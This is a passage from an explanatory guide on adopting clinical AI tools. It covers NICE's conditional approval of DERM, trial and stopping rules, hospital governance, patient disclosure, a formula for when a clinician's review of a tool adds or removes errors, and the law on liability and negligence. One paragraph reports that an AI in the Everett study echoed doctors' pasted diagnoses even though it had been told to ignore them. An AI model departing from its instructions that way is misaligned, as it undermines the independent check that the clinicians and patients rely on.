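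The permission requires a clinician to review the results of patients with black or brown skin, for whom there are few data. The company must report its progress every year, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if the evidence isn't coming. NICE also tells hospitals to consider the three-year limit when they negotiate contracts. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises sites to consider starting with a second clinical reading of each case and moving to autonomous use once they are confident. In March 2026, NICE updated the evidence plan and left the recommendations unchanged.

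The 2025 guidance called for data on accuracy, on how many lesions DERM can assess and on how many patients still need an appointment. Since DERM replaces one step in a longer process, accuracy is a reasonable substitute for measuring its effect on cancer. But clinical experts warned that people with other painful skin conditions might be worse off. People who would have been diagnosed at an urgent appointment may now have to wait for a routine one, so hospitals should measure that wait too.

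DERM did better than most AI tools that NICE has assessed. *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a conference abstract, found that 10 of 16 NICE recommendations on AI limited its use to research. The bigger doubt about conditional use is whether the promised evidence will arrive. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers who carry out these assessments for NICE, found no agreed quality standards for the data and no clear penalty for collecting poor data, apart from a higher risk of rejection later. Under similar agreements for drugs, the evidence has often been late, incomplete or missing. Hospitals also can't usually recover what they spend on training and new computer links if NICE later rejects the tool, and removing it may add to the cost.

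### Is it wrong to wait?

An objector to NICE's draft on DERM, quoted in *Consultation comments and responses*, cited unfilled specialist posts, a backlog of 441,000 appointments and urgent referrals rising by 11% a year. Delay also harms patients, though they are harder to identify than someone whose melanoma the software missed. Where clinicians are scarce, patients without access to the tool may wait six months for a specialist or never see one. But a short-staffed clinic also has less time to catch the software's mistakes or record what happened to patients.

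Early adoption can also make it harder to find out whether a tool works. Once every clinic has it, there is no comparison group, staff have learned from it, and few people want to turn it off for half the patients. American radiologists were using computer-aided detection on most mammograms before large studies found that it brought no improvement.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a network of clinics treats 40,000 patients a year and expects to use a tool for five years. The tool either prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or causes 2, and nobody knows which. The network can adopt it at once, or spend the first year on a trial in which half the patients get it and then keep it only if it helps. If the trial gives the right answer, the expected number of failures prevented is:

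| Chance that the tool helps | Adopt at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 430 |
| 90% | 860 | 806 |

If the network is very unsure, the trial is better even for its own patients. If it is nearly certain, the trial is worse for them, although other networks would still gain from the result. A real trial would sometimes give the wrong answer, and a longer one would have a larger downside. Calling a tool "promising" doesn't show which row applies, so people arguing for speed should say how likely they think the tool is to help, and why.

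A better objection to long trials is that software changes quickly. GPT-4o was already old when the Kenyan results came out. If a new version arrives every year, a three-year trial may test something nobody uses any more. Starting a new trial for each version would be impractical, but a hospital could keep randomising a small share of wards as versions change.

### Who decides, and what they write down first

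Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is the most prominent US guidance for hospitals. The Joint Commission is the country's main hospital accreditor. The guidance, published in September 2025, asks hospitals to:

- set up a formal body to oversee AI, which may be an existing committee, and keep the hospital's board informed
- protect patients' privacy and tell them about the use of AI
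- secure the data and limit what vendors may do with them
- ask vendors how they tested a tool, and keep checking it after installation
- report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation
- look for bias, including in the hospital's own patients
- train staff.

The oversight body can include executives, clinicians, specialists in computing, safety, ethics and privacy, and people the tool will affect, including patients. The AMA also wants to involve front-line staff in each specialty, alongside executives and advisory councils, according to *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025).

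Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, explain that doctors can't make this choice alone because a doctor can use a tool responsibly and still not know whether its developers misused patients' data or built in a bias. Gundersen and Bærøe recommend that doctors and developers work together on most tools, and that the public take part when a technology would fundamentally change how doctors and patients make decisions. Software that discharges patients by itself might need public debate, but a sepsis alert probably doesn't.

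Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, doubt that many hospitals can do all this. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and in one survey only 44% of hospitals using AI had checked it for bias on their own data. They also ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work, when no hospital tests every doctor's competence from scratch. A national body could check accuracy and bias once on a wide range of patients, but it couldn't determine how many alerts the surgical ward's night staff can answer.

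In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on the guidance. The certificate covers a hospital's procedures and doesn't validate individual products, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports. A hospital could therefore earn it while using a tool that nobody has shown to help patients. Courts may also consider the guidance when they judge whether a hospital took reasonable care.

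On the surgical ward, the group should include a nurse who works nights, a doctor who would answer the alerts, someone who can analyse the data, and a former patient or relative. At least one member should have had no part in choosing the product and be free to say no. Before the first alert appears, the group should write down something like this, with its own numbers:

- **The benefit worth having.** Two fewer cases of organ failure or death per 1,000 patients. Since the ward is too small to detect this alone, it will share its data with other hospitals.
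- **The pass mark for the silent run.** At least a quarter of correct alerts come before staff have acted, and no more than three false alarms accompany each correct one.
- **The reasons to stop early.** The tool goes off the same day if following or relying on it seriously harms a patient, and stays off until the group has reviewed the case. It also goes off if needless courses of antibiotics rise by more than 15 per 1,000 patients.
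- **The person who can switch it off.** The senior nurse on duty can do so without asking anyone.
- **The end date.** If the group hasn't decided to keep the tool after 18 months, it goes off.

The last rule reverses the usual default, in which a tool stays on because nobody discusses it, and the contract has to allow for the rule.

Stopping a trial early because the results look good needs more care. If a tool has no effect and researchers check the results five times during the trial, applying the usual 5% significance threshold each time, there is about a 14% chance that the tool will seem to make a difference at least once. Researchers therefore set a stricter threshold for early checks. A team may reasonably stop on weaker evidence when it suspects harm.

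### What patients should be told

A hospital trial normally needs approval from an ethics committee and consent from patients. Committees can waive consent when the risk is minimal and asking everyone would be impracticable, as it may be in a trial that assigns whole wards to use a tool or go without it. In ordinary care, patients consent to their treatment but rarely to each piece of software behind it. So a hospital that switches on an unproven tool for everyone may need less permission than one that gives it to half its patients to find out whether it works. This is hard to justify, because patients in the first hospital face the same unknown risk without anyone learning from it.

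Many ethicists think clinicians must tell patients when they use machine learning. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects four arguments for such a duty, at least for tools that only advise a clinician:

- **Risk.** Patients should know that a tool may be biased or fail in a new hospital. Hatherley replies that if the danger is serious, the hospital should fix the tool, limit its role or not use it. Doctors have biases too, and nobody expects them to announce these to each patient.
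- **Rights.** Ploug and Holm argue that patients may refuse AI because of rational worries about its effect on society, which they can't do if nobody tells them about it. Hatherley thinks this would let patients refuse far too much. Hospitals might even have to keep a second set of scanners without AI.
- **Materiality.** Findley and colleagues argue that information matters if it would change many patients' decisions. Hatherley answers that in a homophobic society many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but this wouldn't oblige the doctor to disclose his sexuality.
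- **Autonomy.** A tool's built-in priorities may differ from the patient's. Hatherley points out that textbooks have such priorities too, and that mentioning an opaque tool doesn't make it any easier to explain.

He also worries that disclosure would protect hospitals more than patients. A hospital could use a poor tool, tell everyone about it and claim to have done its duty.

Some of Hatherley's opponents had already challenged the comparison between tools' biases and doctors' biases. Kiener argues that a tool's biases are more dangerous because the software is opaque and its users grow complacent. Ploug and Holm say that training, colleagues and the threat of lawsuits limit doctors' biases. Hatherley replies that experts often distrust algorithms, and that developers can be sued too. The experiments on automation bias suggest that he overestimates this distrust, at least among less experienced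 clinicians.

His answer about risk also depends on hospitals not relying on a tool until someone has established that it is useful and reliable. Nobody has yet established this for a tool in a pilot or in a three-year period of gathering evidence. A reasonable patient might well want to know that, and this isn't a prejudice like refusing a gay doctor. Hospitals might hide behind disclosure, which is a good reason not to treat a signature as permission for careless use, but not a reason to keep patients uninformed.

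Hatherley's argument doesn't cover software that acts without a clinician, such as DERM in its automated form. NICE says patients must give informed consent before a hospital uses AI in their care, and NHS England has written a template form for DERM. Patients interviewed at four sites liked the speed of the service, though some considered a clinician's review important. To choose sensibly, people need to know how long each route takes and how accurate it is.

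The US guidance is vaguer. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues object that this wording doesn't settle the hard questions. They note that doctors don't ask for consent to use one scalpel instead of another, and ask whether every radiology report would need a disclaimer and how patients would interpret it.

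Disclosure laws vary by place and type of tool. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to add a disclaimer to messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI wrote them, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. That rule doesn't cover a sepsis score. Texas law is broader. Since September 2025, practitioners there have had to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, and since January 2026 a second law has required providers to disclose their use of AI in treatment, though they may do so later in an emergency. EU data protection law gives people a right to information about significant decisions made entirely by automated means, which could cover an automated discharge but not an alert that a nurse assesses.

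On the surgical ward, a few lines in the admission leaflet would probably be enough unless the law requires more. The hospital could use them to explain that software checks each patient's records every hour for signs of sepsis, that a nurse or doctor decides what to do, and that the hospital doesn't yet know whether the software helps, which is the part it will be most tempted to leave out.

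## Arranging the clinician's check on the tool

In its leaflet, the surgical ward promises that a nurse or doctor decides what to do about each alert. This human check, a clinician's review of the output before it affects the patient, can correct the tool's mistakes, but the clinician can also overrule the tool when it is right. A team should estimate which will happen more often before it relies on the check.

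### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong for a share e of patients. The clinician corrects a share c of its wrong answers and wrongly overrides a share o of its right ones. Compared with acting on the output alone, the check changes the error rate by:

o(1 − e) − ce

The first term is the errors she adds and the second the errors she removes. If she corrects 40% of wrong answers and overrides 5% of right ones:

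- At e = 10%, the change is 0.05 × 0.90 − 0.40 × 0.10 = +0.005, or half a percentage point more errors.
- At e = 20%, it is 0.05 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.20 = −0.04, or four points fewer.

The clinician prevents as many errors as she introduces when the tool's error rate, e, equals o/(o + c), here about 11%. If a new version of the tool is wrong only 5% of the time, the same clinician raises the error rate by nearly three percentage points. To avoid adding errors, she would have to override no more than about 2% of the tool's right answers.

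The formula treats c and o as fixed, but they probably change with the tool. AHRQ, a US agency that studies the quality of care, warns that clinicians become less vigilant when a tool is rarely wrong, so c may fall as errors become harder to find. The formula also leaves out the clinician's time. It compares her with the tool alone, but a hospital without the tool may care more about whether she does better with it than without it.

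It also counts all errors equally. On the surgical ward, the tool makes 105 errors per 1,000 patients: 95 false alarms and 10 missed cases of sepsis. If doctors dismiss 57 of the false alarms and 2 of the 40 correct alerts, the errors fall to 50, but two more septic patients may go untreated. If one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the net benefit of the check is still equal to avoiding 39 false alarms. The check doesn't help the 10 patients the tool missed, because doctors had no alert to review.

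The clinician's ability to tell which outputs are wrong matters most. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models a clinician who can't tell, and so is as likely to follow a wrong output as a right one. Her final error rate is then a weighted average of the tool's error rate and her own unaided rate. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, she is wrong 20% of the time on her own, and she follows the tool in 80% of cases, her final error rate is 12%, which is worse than the tool alone.

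### What experiments on human-AI teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

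Two tasks from one set of experiments make the difference clear. The AI was right 73% of the time in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The tool's error rate, e, was 27% in both tasks, but with people involved the error rate rose by four percentage points in the first and fell by 17 in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A team should therefore find out how accurate its clinicians are without the tool before it asks them to check it.

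Results in medicine look similar. Liu and colleagues' 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, about 86% of which reported positive findings. Most of these compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working alone, which is an easier test than having to beat the AI alone as well, and few measured patient outcomes.

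A randomised trial tested the order in which doctor and AI give their views. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first. Others wrote their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise.

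| | Mean score | Mean time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | – |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither group did better than the AI alone, or significantly worse.

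The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI, not from a separate group, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from a second look at the case. After they saw the AI, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant improvement when doctors used ordinary GPT-4. Everett and colleagues credit their redesigned system for the better result in their trial. The redesign may well have helped, but experience with generative AI could also explain some of the difference, since 32% of doctors in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in theirs.

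### From written cases to patients, and from old models to new ones

Imaging research gives a rough idea of how much these gains may shrink in practice. Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies. Half of the 107 results tested for statistical significance showed an improvement with the software. In studies that used realistic patients and the information doctors normally have, only 4 of 20 did.

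In a typical test in that review, 44% of the cases had the disease. A radiologist who expects disease in nearly half of the images searches harder than one who finds it in five of a thousand. A doctor reading a written case also has the relevant facts in front of her, while on a ward she has to collect them between interruptions. But she can examine a real patient and notice something the software doesn't know, so c could be higher on a quiet ward than in an experiment. I expect it to be lower on most busy wards, but few studies have measured it.

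The models are also old. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, and Everett and colleagues ran theirs in the winter of 2024–25. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, compared newer models' second opinions on 190 difficult published cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every part of the test. Nobody gave those opinions to doctors, so the test doesn't show how a doctor's check would change the results.

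### Five arrangements compared

The clinician can read first or second, or the software can decide which cases she reads. She can also review only a sample, or nothing. Suppose software looks for pneumonia on 1,000 chest X-rays and is wrong about 100. A doctor reading alone takes four minutes per image and is wrong about 160, including 40 of the software's 100. With invented figures for the rest:

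| Arrangement | Doctor's time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first, then the tool's answer | 73 hours | 85 |
| Tool first, and the doctor checks every answer | 50 hours | 105 |
| Tool as a filter, and the doctor checks the 400 least certain answers | 20 hours | 84 |
| Review of a random sample of 50 | 2.5 hours | About 100 |
| No review | None | 100 |

When the clinician reads the images first, she and the tool disagree about 180 of them. She spends two more minutes on each of these and gets three-quarters right, which leaves 45 errors, plus the 40 images that both got wrong. This order saves no time, but it protects her judgement from anchoring and records what she thought beforehand, which may also matter to jurors.

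The check also works only if the tool's answer is independent of the clinician's. In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors pasted their answers into an AI before it gave its own. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answers partly shaped the AI's, even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore them. Software should therefore produce its answer before it receives the clinician's. A sepsis score that uses antibiotics as an input has much the same flaw, because a clinician may have prescribed them after suspecting sepsis.

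**When the doctor sees the tool's answer first**, she needs three minutes per image, corrects 40% of the wrong answers and overrides 5% of the right ones. This arrangement is the most likely to produce automation bias, and in this example it is worse than no check. It can still be a good choice for drafting. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* cites a study in which AI drafts of chest X-ray reports made radiologists faster and more sensitive without lowering the reports' overall quality. In a trial that Mitchell (2025) describes in *Better Together*, however, physicians with a chatbot made safer decisions but spent longer on each case.

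**Tool as a filter.** The doctor checks only the software's lowest-confidence answers. The software is wrong on 80 of the 400 lowest-confidence answers and 20 of the other 600. Checking the 400 removes 16 errors. Checking the other 600 would add 21, because the doctor would wrongly override more answers than she corrected. Checking only the 400 therefore leaves fewer errors than checking all 1,000, with less than half the work. The Swedish breast screening trial used a cautious version, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

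The filter depends on the software's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, and nobody reviews the 20 errors it made with high confidence. If these are mostly missed cases of severe pneumonia, 84 errors could be worse than 105. A team should count the serious errors among the cleared cases before it stops reading them.

**Sample or no review.** Reviewing a sample of 50 images protects almost no patients from the tool's errors, but it can show the hospital that the tool has got worse. Skipping review makes sense only when the tool has performed well enough on its own in practice. Researchers have begun to test this in eye care, where 20 of the 109 reports in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* concerned autonomous AI.

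Studies disagree about the best reading order. Vasey and colleagues found improvement more often when clinicians decided before seeing the tool's output, while the 52-study review favoured considering the clinician's judgement and the output together over passing the case from one to the other. Until a team has its own figures, having the clinician decide first seems the safer default where a wrong suggestion could do serious harm and staff have time. Where staff don't have time, using the tool as a filter is better, provided that someone has checked the cases it cleared.

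### Is the clinician in the loop a safeguard?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in the BMJ in May 2026, argues that the clinician's check on an AI tool isn't reliable. It describes a doctor who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

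Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement moves responsibility for the software's safety from developers to doctors. It assumes that busy doctors can care for patients and also catch the mistakes of a system whose workings they can't see. A Lancet viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), calls human oversight more "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Even Robert Wachter, who defends doctors' place in medicine, co-wrote *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024).

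The formula supports much of this. A doctor who doesn't have time to check properly may correct only 20% of the tool's wrong answers. If she also overrides 5% of its right ones, her check helps only when the tool is wrong more than a fifth of the time, and a tool with that error rate probably shouldn't be in use.

The fact that a check can fail isn't enough reason for the hospital to remove the clinician, because there is much better evidence that checks can fail than that patients do well without them. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, people and AI make different errors, and groups that included several of each were the most accurate. That study tested groups on written cases, so it doesn't show that one tired doctor clicking "approve" improves accuracy, but it does suggest that a human check could add something.

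Clinicians do more than correct the tool's errors. *News and views*, from a medical defence organisation, points out that patients also need them to discuss uncertain outcomes and obtain consent, though it accepts that human oversight may not always be the safest arrangement. Most patients want that oversight for now; in a survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% considered an endoscopist's oversight necessary. Their preference deserves respect, but it doesn't make the check effective.

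*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), by the law professor Nicholson Price, examines how much of governing AI falls to individual clinicians. Price suggests a compromise between the two positions. He wants hospitals to give clinicians a limited, well-defined role now and regulators to test later systems as tools that must work without constant review, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). His approach is sensible for clinics with no specialist to check the tool. A hospital that already relies on its doctors to make a poor tool safe should fix or drop the tool first.

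### What a real check needs

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A team can turn these conditions into arrangements it can inspect, and should add feedback.

The hospital should measure how long a proper check takes and set aside that time in the rota. If each image needs three minutes, checking 100 takes a clinician five hours. If she has only two hours, she should check 40 images chosen in advance rather than rush through all 100.

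**Information the tool lacks.** A clinician who sees only the scan the tool used is likely to make some of the same mistakes. The nurse Adam Hart could correct a sepsis protocol because he had seen his patient's dialysis catheter. The best person to check an alert is therefore often the one at the bedside, even if someone in a central monitoring room has more training. The person checking also needs to know which inputs the tool uses and where it tends to fail.

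**Authority without penalty.** *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that staff who oversee a high-risk system must have the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. For an individual patient, overruling the tool should take no more clicks, signatures or phone calls than following it. The drawback is that extra paperwork would discourage wrong overrides as well as right ones. If it halved both, it would halve the check's net benefit when the tool is wrong 20% of the time and its net harm when the tool is wrong 10% of the time. But a hospital worried about wrong overrides would do better to teach staff when the tool is reliable than to make them afraid to overrule it.

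**Feedback.** Clinicians can't learn when to trust a tool if they never find out whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though that estimate is uncertain. No study had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

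Feedback is easy to give when a biopsy confirms or rules out the diagnosis. It is harder for sepsis, because a patient who recovers on antibiotics may never have needed them. For scans, the team could mix in old cases with known answers, including some the tool got wrong, and measure c and o directly. The team would need about 90 wrong outputs to estimate a c of 40% to within 10 percentage points. It should tell staff in advance that some cases will be tests, but not which ones.

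### When the clinician and the tool disagree

Philosophers differ about whose view should prevail, but staff on a night shift need to know what to do next. A ward could adopt this procedure:

1. If the patient might come to harm while people discuss the disagreement, take the urgent, low-risk steps at once.
2. Check the inputs. Is this the right patient, are the values recent, and does anything important never reach the software?
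3. Say what the disagreement is about. If it is a fact, repeat the measurement or look at the scan again. If it is the size of a risk, ask whether the tool has been tested on patients like this one. If it is how to weigh the risks, ask the patient.
4. Overrule the tool if there is a specific reason to think it wrong here, and note the reason in a line. If there is none and the tool has the better record on this question, lean toward its answer.
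5. If the stakes are high and doubt remains, call a colleague. Describe the patient before revealing either answer, so that the colleague isn't anchored too. Agree on a time limit, after which the clinician in charge decides.
6. Set a time to look again, and say what finding would change the plan.
7. Record both answers and what happened. Review some cases in which the clinician and the tool agreed as well, since both may have been wrong.

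The sixth step draws on Pozzi and colleagues' suggestion that clinicians can sometimes adjust the plan a little and see how the patient responds.

When the 71-year-old's score reaches 46, her doctor thinks pain explains the fast pulse. The doctor examines her, finds no obvious source of infection and sees that the latest blood results are nine hours old. She orders new blood tests, takes blood cultures, treats the pain and arranges to return in an hour. If the pulse settles and the new results are normal, she will hold off on antibiotics and ask the nurse to keep watching the patient. If the pulse stays high after the pain has gone, pain doesn't explain it, and she will start antibiotics.

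## Settling who answers for harm

Suppose the 71-year-old's pulse settles after the doctor treats her pain. The new blood results are normal, so the doctor holds off on antibiotics. By morning the patient is in intensive care with septic shock. The alert was right, and her family wants to know who is responsible for the delay.

Moral and legal responsibility for harm can differ. A doctor may have made a reasonable decision and still owe the family an explanation. A company may have to pay for a faulty product even if nobody there was careless.

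### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that harm was likely. A prediction tool can make both conditions harder to meet. The ward doctor didn't choose the definition of sepsis or the alert threshold, and she can't see why a patient's score was 46 rather than 20. The developers know how the model works but have never heard of that patient. The manager who set the threshold knew that it would misclassify some patients, but not which ones.

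When no one seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because even their makers can't fully predict what they will do.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks the harm can still be traced to human choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes his proposal, which follows a harm back through five layers. For the sepsis tool, these would be roughly:

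- what the developer set the model to predict, such as sepsis that clinicians had recognised
- which patients' records the model learned from
- where the hospital put the tool, with what threshold and what protocol
- what users type in or ask for, which matters more for a chatbot than for a sepsis score
- whether anyone kept checking the tool afterwards.

In Hilbert's view, a developer that couldn't have predicted a particular output is still responsible for known kinds of failure. This seems right, because a company that sells a sepsis model knows the model will miss some patients and can find out which groups it misses most often.

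His layers show who made choices, but not whether any of them chose badly. The 71-year-old's doctor examined her, ordered tests and came back, and perhaps everyone else was just as careful. In that case nobody is to blame, and patients were harmed after careful decisions before hospitals had computers too. It is more worrying if somebody chose badly and everyone can blame someone else. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for a similar situation, in which the law exists but nobody has clearly divided up the work of testing, monitoring and correcting the tool.

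### Duties beforehand and blame afterwards

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2024) distinguishes prospective responsibility, the duties people have before anything goes wrong, from retrospective responsibility, the blame or credit they deserve afterwards. A hospital that never tested its sepsis tool has failed in a duty even if no patient has come to harm, while a doctor can fulfil all her duties and still lose a patient. Agreeing on duties beforehand makes it easier to judge people fairly later, because each can be held to what they had accepted and were able to do.

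Smith and colleagues argue that developers and clinicians should share moral responsibility for the outcome of a decision made with the developers' software. Companies design these products to influence decisions, and they can foresee some of the consequences. Smith and colleagues therefore object to the companies' usual position, which is that the product only informs a decision and the clinician, who makes it, is responsible for whatever follows.

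A useful way to divide responsibility for harm is by who could have foreseen it. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so its developers were much better placed than a ward doctor to foresee that some alerts would come after treatment had started. They were less able to foresee that a hospital would leave one nurse to answer every alert at night. But the test has to include what a company *should* have foreseen, or a company could reduce its responsibility by testing its product less.

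### The clinician as a liability sink

*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that clinicians could absorb legal liability as a heat sink absorbs heat from other parts of a machine. In the standard arrangement, the software recommends something, and the clinician does little more than check that it makes sense. She is then accountable for the decision without enough understanding of the recommendation or enough practical control over it. The paper also warns that clinicians may become "second victims", distressed by harm to a patient in their care. It adds that this arrangement makes poor use of clinicians, who are at their best when they respond to what a patient wants.

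Toro-Tobon and colleagues have the same worry about the doctor who overrides a flagged thyroid nodule. A US anti-discrimination rule can add to the burden on doctors. According to the AMA, which opposed the original proposal, the rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. A doctor who has seen 30 of a model's alerts can't tell whether it misses sepsis more often in one group, so only fairly modest efforts can reasonably be expected of her. A hospital is better placed to check, because it can compare the model's errors across thousands of patients.

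Others insist that the clinician must remain answerable. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes a panelist who said physicians using AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", although he also wanted the law to require developers to be more open. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that the leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI. There are good reasons for this view. The patient needs someone who can explain what happened, and the clinician may be the only person who has seen both the alert and the patient. A clinician who answered for nothing would also have less reason to check the alert.

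Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the meanings of "accountable". Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, distinguishes accountability as responsibility, as good conduct and as redress, which means putting things right for the person harmed. The ward doctor should explain her decision to the family and answer for how she examined the patient and what she did about the alert. It doesn't follow that she should take the blame for a fault in the model, or that the family's compensation should depend on finding her at fault.

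In practice, too, the person blamed for harm is often not the one who pays for it. In England, the NHS normally pays when a hospital doctor it employs is negligent. The doctor will still remember the patient, and her employer or the medical regulator may investigate her.

### What the law of negligence expects

To win a negligence claim, a patient must generally show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused the harm. The standard of care is the level of care legally required of a reasonably competent clinician, so a decision can be wrong without being negligent.

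English courts apply the standard through two cases, which the legal scholar Amelie Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had given him no relaxant drug and had not held him down. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to do either. The defendants were not negligent, because they had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted. In *Bolitho* (1997), a child died after a doctor failed to intubate him. The court again found no negligence, but it held that the medical opinion a doctor relies on must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a common practice if the experts can't defend it.

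Expert panels disagree, for example, about software that detects polyps during colonoscopy. Under *Bolam*, a doctor who used it and a doctor who didn't could probably each find a responsible body of opinion supporting her.

*Bolitho* matters more when a profession is slow to change. Courts have used it to examine why a doctor didn't use an available test, and have found that decision indefensible where even a small chance of serious harm called for a referral. A hospital couldn't defend ignoring a proven, cheap sepsis tool just by showing that every other hospital ignored it too.

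### When a doctor may, must or must not use a tool

Since Berz thinks statistical superiority isn't enough to create a legal duty, she sets out further conditions, which come to roughly this:

| | Using the tool | Following its output |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor may** | if regulators have approved it for this purpose and the patient has given informed consent | if the output fits the other evidence, or she has confirmed it by other means |
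| **She must, unless she can give a good reason** | if a body such as NICE also recommends it, and she can find out its scope, data and limits | if it also applies to this patient and she can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it |
| **She must not** | if it lacks approval, or she would be using it outside its intended scope | if it contradicts clear clinical signs and she makes no further checks |

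A doctor might have a good reason for not using a recommended tool if it was unavailable, the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or the patient refused. "Mere unease" would not be enough. Berz expects that once most doctors rely on a tool for a certain task, using it will become part of ordinary competent practice, even without a formal recommendation.

By this test, the ward doctor had no legal duty to follow the sepsis alert, because no such body had recommended the tool and she could see only a score. DERM, the skin lesion tool, is a harder case. NICE's three-year permission makes using it easier to defend, but it would be odd to call a hospital negligent for declining a tool that NICE has approved only while the company gathers evidence.

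Berz also worries that a tool can reduce errors on average while increasing them for some patients. Suppose a tool reduces diagnostic errors from 100 to 60 per 1,000 patients, but among the 50 who have a rare condition, errors rise from 5 to 15. A duty based on the overall figure would require doctors to use the tool even for those 50. Negligence depends on what was reasonable for the individual patient, so the law should allow a doctor to depart from the tool when she knows that her patient belongs to such a group.

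Her requirement that the doctor understand each output is less convincing. She suggests heat maps on scans and lists of the factors that contributed most to a score, but experiments have found little evidence that such explanations help clinicians notice bad advice. Her rule would also let a doctor ignore an opaque tool even if it had saved lives in several trials. Mishra argues that explanations aren't necessary for an acceptable standard of care. It seems better to require that doctors know where a tool has been tested and where it tends to fail, and to ask for an explanation of an individual output only if it would help them or the patient decide.

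### Would the law require doctors to use better machines?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, expect something much closer to an automatic duty. They argue that once machines are demonstrably better at a kind of diagnosis, existing US malpractice law will make using them the standard of care. They see this as a danger, because the law could then push doctors out of diagnosis:

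1. Doctors and hospitals use the machine because they could lose a lawsuit if they didn't.
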